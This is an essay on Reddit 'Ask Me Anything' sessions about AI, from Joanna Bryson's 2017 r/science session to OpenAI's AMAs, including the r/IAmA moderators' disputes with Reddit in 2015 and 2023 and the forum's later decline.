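In January 2017, Joanna Bryson, a professor of AI who was advising the European Parliament and other bodies, took questions on r/science. Asked about Hawking's statement that full AI could end the human race, Bryson (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, answered that Hawking had said nothing that Bostrom hadn't, and that neither of them "does" AI. She thought the worry was misdirected and that the superintelligence explosion had already happened. About 10,000 years ago, she argued, probably because of writing, people gained a memory outside their heads and began to dominate the planet. She thought stories about a machine that improves itself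 until nobody can stop it describe what companies and governments already do with humans still inside them.

Bryson's remark about credentials doesn't answer Hawking's argument, since a physicist can be right about AI. Her point about companies is more useful because it identifies a similar danger in organisations that already exist, but it doesn't rule out machines adding to that danger. A user called smackson asked her a harder question, which was whether all the academic work on safety would be for nothing if a company or a secret government programme could gain an advantage by taking risks with AI. She called this overly pessimistic, pointed to humanity's record of cooperation and went on to discuss inequality and sustainability. Muehlhauser, asked nearly the same thing in 2012, had called it a "Very serious problem" because the incentives favoured fast development over safe development.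 Readers who saw only one of these sessions would have got opposite impressions of what specialists believed, depending on which one they saw.

Bryson was most definite about robots' rights. She argued that because people design robots completely, they can give robots backups and make sure robots do not suffer, and that "we are obliged to build robots we are not obliged to". She also wanted designers to set firm limits on what a machine can do or know, rather than rely on teaching it to behave.

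Other hosts on r/science partly shared her priorities. In another session of the *Science AMA Series*, computer scientists and ethicists called killer robots a concern but gave priority to the difficulty of fitting autonomous systems into society. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) brought researchers from Google, Microsoft and Facebook, who introduced their field through digital assistants such as Siri and Cortana.

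### AI on r/IAmA and r/books

r/IAmA had its own hosts from the AI industry, among them the team behind IBM's question-answering computer Watson and, in January 2015, Elon Musk. But a host's connection with AI did not determine what people asked. Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who founded a software company, held two sessions there in 2016. The transcript that Wolfram (2016), in *Reddit Ask-Me-Anything Event (AMA; 2/23/16)*, put on his website begins with a question about his go-to dinner.

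Aaron Halfaker, who built AI tools for Wikipedia's volunteer editors, announced an r/IAmA session for 1 June 2017 in Wikimedia's *Join my Reddit AMA about Wikipedia and ethical, transparent AI* (2017). The planned subject was using AI to counter vandalism on Wikipedia while making the site more welcoming to newcomers.

Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, held a session on r/books rather than r/IAmA on 16 December 2019 to discuss *Human Compatible*, his book about keeping AI under human control. He set aside two hours to answer questions, which users could start posting an hour beforehand.

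Wesley Wildman, a philosopher and theologian at Boston University, answered questions on r/IAmA, according to the university's announcement, *Reddit I/AmA with CDS Prof. Wesley Wildman*. The session took place on 27 February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, and dealt mainly with AI-generated text in education. One user asked about the main ethical risk of more capable AI, both in universities and in society at large. Boston University's *Prof. Wesley Wildman hosts “Ask Me Anything” Forum on Social Platform Reddit* reported that the thread had 212 comments and that 88 percent of its votes were upvotes. The university said the session was so popular that he could not answer every question, but the average r/IAmA thread in 2015 had drawn more than 212 comments.

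### What scientists and the public got from AMAs

Alastair McCloskey, who promoted academic research for the University of Sheffield, thought no other platform could match AMAs for reach and engagement. In *Why science communicators should mourn the loss of reddit's Ask Me Anything* (2018), he wrote that in the sessions he helped with, teachers, students, policy people and other scientists questioned researchers' methods and got full replies within minutes. Twitter limited the length of a post, and on Facebook a university had to build an audience or pay for one. AMAs also leave a searchable record. Bryson's session has a DOI, the permanent identifier that scholarly articles carry.

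Hara and colleagues contacted 315 scientists who had hosted sessions on r/science between October 2016 and June 2017, and 70 completed their survey. About 95 percent of those respondents called the experience positive or very positive, none called it negative, and 93 percent said they would probably do it again. The researchers suspected that hosts with worse experiences had not replied, which is plausible given the low response rate. The survey did not measure what readers learned.

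Their close reading of six sessions, none about AI, shows a tradeoff between answering more questions and answering them in detail. A chemist working alone answered 18 percent of questions, usually in a paragraph or more. Two biologists answered 70 percent by writing very short replies, while six medical researchers shared the work and answered 74 percent. A host who wants to explain an unfamiliar argument about AI therefore has good reason to bring colleagues.

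r/science let users display credentials that its moderators had checked, but these users wrote only 30 of the 1,363 posts in the six sessions. Nearly all the verified expertise came from the hosts, so a mistake could easily go uncorrected unless the host noticed it. When a user asked Riesselman about Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented their own language, he first explained the episode with the wrong technique. After talking to a colleague, he found the research paper and added a correction. The bots had learned to negotiate from about 6,000 human dialogues, and nothing had forced them to stick to English. Newspaper readers would seldom see an expert change an answer so openly, though anyone who left before the edit would have missed the correction.

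Jokes can also be useful. American Scientist's *Ask Me Anything about Science Outreach* (2019) describes a shark biologist who received more than 600 questions in three hours, some of them about the film *Sharknado*. One of his serious answers inspired a reader to pursue a career in marine biology. Jessica Abbazio, who worked on the survey with Hara, compared part of the conversation to the talk between sessions at a conference, where people are franker than on stage. A joke may well keep readers on a page long enough to find something serious. In the Harvard session, though, the joke about sex robots led to no discussion of AI.

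The large audiences on r/science were also partly due to its moderators. McCloskey reported that they hid or deleted popular posts so that AMAs could reach Reddit's front page. The head moderator defended this by saying that Reddit's users enjoy science but don't go looking for it. After Reddit made such manipulation harder and opened the front page to thousands of smaller subreddits, discussions of subjects such as genomic medicine lost out to animal GIFs. When the series ended, the moderators directed future hosts to r/IAmA. McCloskey expected famous scientists to reach the front page from there, but he feared that researchers in fields that attract trolls would stay away because r/IAmA lacked the support and strict moderation they were used to.

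## What the moderators stopped doing in 2023 and what followed

McCloskey worried that r/IAmA would give scientists too little support, but celebrities had long had plenty. Unpaid moderators did much of the work of inviting famous guests, explaining the forum to their publicists, agreeing on times, checking identities and telling users when to come. Until 2015 they shared this work with Victoria Taylor, a Reddit employee who organised and scheduled sessions. According to The Next Web's *Here’s why you can’t read Reddit’s Ask Me Anything threads right now* (2015), she often sat beside the guest and typed the answers, so a guest who had never used Reddit could just talk.

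### The dismissal of Victoria Taylor

Reddit dismissed Taylor on 2 July 2015 without telling the moderators. Search Engine Journal (2015) reported that they found out from a guest's agent, who wrote to them after the guest arrived in New York for a session and Taylor wasn't there. The moderators made r/IAmA private, which shut out everyone else, while they worked out how to run the sessions already scheduled. Moderators of at least 265 other forums closed theirs in solidarity, according to Business Insider's *Reddit is in utter chaos*.

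r/IAmA reopened after about a day. Two of its moderators, Brian Lynch and Courtnie Swearingen, then explained themselves in The New York Times' *Why We Shut Down Reddit’s ‘Ask Me Anything’ Forum* (2015). They wrote that Reddit's managers kept making critical changes without apparent care for the volunteers who ran its forums, and that Taylor's dismissal was only the latest case. They also doubted that companies living off free labour understood what made an online community work. Reddit had still not said why it dismissed her, The Next Web (2015) noted. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive, attributed the decision to one of the company's co-founders, according to Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Ex-Reddit CEO claims beloved employee was fired by co-founder*.

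### The dispute over outside apps

The 2023 dispute was over Reddit's plan to charge for heavy use of its API (application programming interface), which lets other programs request data from the site. Developers had used the API for free to build phone apps, and many moderators relied on those apps to remove spam and hateful posts. Reddit announced that from 1 July it would charge the API's heaviest users 24 cents for every 1,000 requests.

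Christian Selig, who developed the popular app Apollo, expected a bill of about $20 million a year, which at that price would cover about 83 billion requests. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, disputed the estimate and said that supporting the outside apps cost Reddit about $10 million a year in infrastructure alone (Grantham-Philips, 2023, *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums*). Experts quoted in the same article pointed out that Reddit would also be able to charge AI companies, which had been using its data for free to develop their models.

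Reddit promised that moderators' own tools and bots would stay free, and said that moderators already took 93 percent of their actions through its official site and apps. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, replied in Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) that many moderators still needed outside apps and archives of old posts to work effectively. Both claims may be true, since a count of actions doesn't show which ones were difficult.

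On 12 June moderators began a blackout that closed nearly 9,000 of Reddit's more than 100,000 active subreddits. More than 4,000 were still closed that Friday. Huffman said the company was "not negotiating" and that the forums would not stay offline indefinitely, even if Reddit had to find new moderators.

### Seven jobs the moderators gave up

r/IAmA stayed open throughout, because its moderators thought that closing it would achieve nothing. On 1 July they announced that they would run it like an average subreddit. They would still remove spam and enforce the rules, but r/IAmA's volunteers would give up seven other jobs.

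The moderators would stop approaching celebrities and writing to guests and publicists to arrange sessions and teach them the format. They would also stop verifying hosts in confidence, a service that probably mattered most to people who wanted to stay anonymous.

The moderators would stop running the public calendar and its reminders, as well as a separate website where guests could book a time and prove their identity in advance. The moderators had also used that site to promote sessions on social media. The last two jobs they would drop were copying sessions to sister subreddits sorted by subject and running bots, including one that labelled a post while its host was answering.

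Hosts still had to provide proof, but the moderators would no longer check every post closely. They would act when users reported a fake, and they warned readers to "pay more attention". An impostor could therefore continue until somebody noticed, and readers could no longer assume that a moderator had checked the proof.

Several users admired the announcement as a sensible form of protest. The moderators replied that it wasn't a protest, because they didn't expect Reddit to change. They had lost interest in doing extra work for a company that kept making it harder. They had also seen Reddit replace moderators who stopped working altogether, and one wrote that they would prefer not to be removed.

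The announcement resembled a strike in that the moderators withdrew the work that benefited Reddit most and suggested that the company pay someone to do it. But they didn't promise to resume it if Reddit lowered its prices. They asked themselves whether the change would undermine most of what made r/IAmA special and answered, "Probably." Anyone could still host a session, and the moderators had said they would recruit replacements for those who stepped back, but Quartz reported that they were quitting, "effectively ending the Reddit AMAs as we know them".

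The r/IAmA moderators said that hundreds of applications yielded only four or five good recruits, who needed months of training, and that half of them quit within six months.

### Did r/IAmA decline because of this?

Nobody seems to have compared the numbers of sessions, famous guests or votes before and after July 2023. The data that Arumae and colleagues analysed end in 2016. Subscriber totals don't help much, because people who lose interest in a forum rarely unsubscribe. r/IAmA had about 22.5 million subscribers when the moderators made their announcement and has about the same number in 2026.

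A copy of r/IAmA's front page from about 10 November 2024 gives a rough idea of what remained. The calendar was empty, and five of the 15 posts dated from 1 to 10 November only directed readers to sessions on other subreddits. The hosts of the other ten included a therapist for anxious mothers, pain researchers and a man who had sued officials in India after refusing to pay a bribe. The post by Lauren Miller, who had sued Texas over its abortion bans, scored 10,260 points, and none of the other nine reached 200. The most popular AMA of 2022, by the actor Nicolas Cage, had received 238,500 upvotes.

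The ten sessions averaged 94 comments, and half had 35 or fewer. In 2015, threads averaged 339 posts. The forum was getting about one new session of its own a day, compared with an average of 11 threads a day in 2015. This looks like a steep decline, but ten days around a presidential election are a small sample, and the copy may leave out posts that moderators had removed. The figures also don't show when in those nine years the decline happened.

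The moderators blamed the fading of small sessions on Reddit's decision to end the default subreddits in 2017. When a user hoped that r/IAmA might go back to janitors and bakers, they answered that such people had never stopped hosting. Readers had stopped seeing them because a small post now had to compete with posts from thousands of other forums for a place on the front page. The history of r/science supports this. Its sessions often received tens of thousands of upvotes, McCloskey wrote, and it had hundreds of moderators, yet its series ended within about a year of Reddit's changes to the front page. More volunteer work would probably not have saved r/IAmA's small sessions either.

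But the end of the defaults doesn't explain a loss of celebrities, who could still reach the front page, as Cage did five years later. If the volunteer moderators' withdrawal did damage, it should show up among famous guests, whom they had recruited and coached. After Taylor's dismissal in 2015, the moderators carried on and famous guests kept coming, so losing a paid coordinator did not by itself end celebrity AMAs. But in 2023 Reddit laid off the employee who helped coordinate AMAs only a few weeks before the moderators withdrew, so the effects of the two losses can't be separated.

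Guests also had more alternatives to r/IAmA. Podcasts gave authors a long conversation with a single interviewer, and companies could take questions on subreddits devoted to their own products. There are plenty of examples of both, but no count of guests who chose them over r/IAmA. The end of the defaults is therefore the best-supported explanation, though only for small sessions. If fewer celebrities took part, the moderators' withdrawal is a plausible reason.

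### Reddit's replacement for the calendar

Reddit took over some of the work the moderators had stopped doing. Anthony Po, who had organised a lookalike contest for the actor Timothée Chalamet, wrote in his November 2024 session that Reddit had asked him to host it.

The company had also built an AMA tool, announced on 14 May 2024, according to iPhone in Canada's *Reddit Launches New Tools for Better AMA Experiences* (2024). Hosts previously needed one post to advertise a session and another to begin it, but can now schedule it up to 21 days ahead in a single post, The Hindu explained. Users can ask for a reminder and sort questions into answered and unanswered, which makes it easier to see what a host skipped. A host can add up to five other people, whose answers are labelled, The Verge reported as Reddit prepared to release the tool sitewide.

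The tool replaces the old calendar and some of the bots, but not the work of persuading reluctant guests to come or checking private evidence of identity. Because it works across Reddit, hosts have one less reason to choose r/IAmA.

Reddit now also sells promotion for AMA sessions, which r/IAmA's moderators used to promote for free. Search Engine Land's *Reddit introduces business analytics tools and AMA ads* describes an ad format made for them. More than 1,000 users signed up in advance for a session by the cosmetics retailer Sephora, according to Media in Canada's *Reddit brings ads to its AMA format*.

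### Questions about AI on r/askscience

On the day Reddit announced its tool, Furong Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who works on making machine learning trustworthy, answered questions for two hours with two of her doctoral students. Huang's home page lists the session under "AskScience AMA Series", which suggests it took place on r/askscience, a subreddit where the public asks scientists questions.

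*Computer Science Assistant Professor Furong Huang Answers Questions About Artificial Intelligence*, an edited text from the University of Maryland, contains nine questions. A software developer asked whether AI was just a long series of "IF" statements. Huang explained that a model learns patterns from examples, so after seeing labelled pictures of cats and dogs, it can recognise a cat it has never seen. Another user asked how a person with a moral compass could work on generative AI, given its likely harms. Huang described her group's work on watermarks, which help people detect text and images made by AI. Her student Souradip Chakraborty said that technology was neutral and that everything depended on who used it.

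A scientist asked how anyone could trust AI when it learns to produce plausible output, so its mistakes may be exactly the ones readers don't catch. Huang mentioned research on false statements by AI, but then turned to defending models against attackers who keep adapting. That is a different problem, because the mistakes the scientist described can happen without an attacker. Huang gave her clearest warning when asked what excited her. She said that autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could do significant harm and that developers had to make them very safe before deploying them. None of the nine questions was about human extinction.

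### OpenAI among its own users

OpenAI held its 31 October 2024 session on r/ChatGPT, as CCStartup's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman had an AMA on Reddit* (2024) reported. It had launched a search feature that morning. Chief executive Sam Altman and several colleagues answered questions for an hour and a half. Martin's blog post *redditで開催されたOpenAIのAMAの回答まとめ* collects about 60 of the exchanges in Japanese and English.

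Many questions were about features, prices and release dates. Altman said OpenAI believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was achievable with existing hardware. When a user asked whether safety was delaying Sora, OpenAI's video generator, chief product officer Kevin Weil said the company had to get "safety/impersonation/other things right" but also needed to improve the model and find more computing power.

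One user asked each of the five hosts a separate question, and asked Altman which effects of AI on society kept him awake. Only the head of engineering replied, about the design of ChatGPT's voice feature. In a reply elsewhere in the session, Weil named sushi as his favourite pasta. Another user asked how OpenAI was coping with the departure of senior staff and how close it was to AGI, and got an answer only about the departures.

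Altman also admitted that he sometimes used ChatGPT to write his answers, and asked whether the user could tell. Proof of a host's identity doesn't show whether the host wrote the answers.

OpenAI returned on 31 January 2025, this time to r/OpenAI, and invited questions about its new model o3-mini and anything else "within reason", according to the OpenAI community forum's *Reddit AMA with OpenAI's Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*. News coverage concentrated on Altman's admission that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, a phrase Fortune used in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

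When a user asked about recursive self-improvement, the process behind the intelligence explosion that Muehlhauser had described to r/Futurology, Altman said he now thought a "fast takeoff", meaning very rapid progress of this kind, more plausible than he had a couple of years earlier. Muehlhauser had explained why he expected an intelligence explosion to go badly, but Altman's remark, as quoted in McKay's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, includes neither a reason for the change nor a plan. Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) cautioned that Altman was notorious for overpromising. Even so, the remark matters for AI risk because the head of a leading AI company made it to his customers.

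Another user asked about OpenAI's work with American national laboratories on nuclear defence. Weil said the scientists there knew the models' limits, and he saw no chance that they would "just YOLO some model output into a nuclear calculation" (use it without checking). His answer relies on their good judgement and doesn't address the chance that careful people might miss an error, which was the worry the scientist had raised with Huang.

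More than half of the published questions to Huang concerned faults or harms, a much larger share than in OpenAI's first session. This is partly because people who use a product every day want to know when it will improve. The hosts also differed, since only OpenAI could announce its release dates, and a professor known for work on trustworthy AI attracts questions about trust. A company's session can still be more informative on some points, because Altman knew things about OpenAI's plans that no outside researcher could. But users could do little to make him explain a short answer, and critical questions had to compete with customers' requests for features such as a longer memory and a singing voice.

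OpenAI kept holding sessions on Reddit. Its community forum lists one with the team behind its programming tool Codex on 17 September 2025 and another about its developer conference on 9 October. Universities also continued to hold sessions. Later in October, the chemist Pratyush Tiwary took questions about AI in drug discovery, according to the University of Maryland's *Theoretical Chemist Pratyush Tiwary Answers Questions About Artificial Chemical Intelligence*.

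Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book against building superintelligence, on podcasts. Soares is president of the organisation Muehlhauser once ran, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Harris (2025) interviewed both men in *Can We Survive AI?* on 16 September. Two days later, Soares argued for an international ban on research towards superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). These appearances don't show that either man avoided Reddit, since an author can do both. A podcast interviewer can return to a point until the guest has explained it, which few Reddit users manage, but listeners depend on the interviewer to ask their questions.
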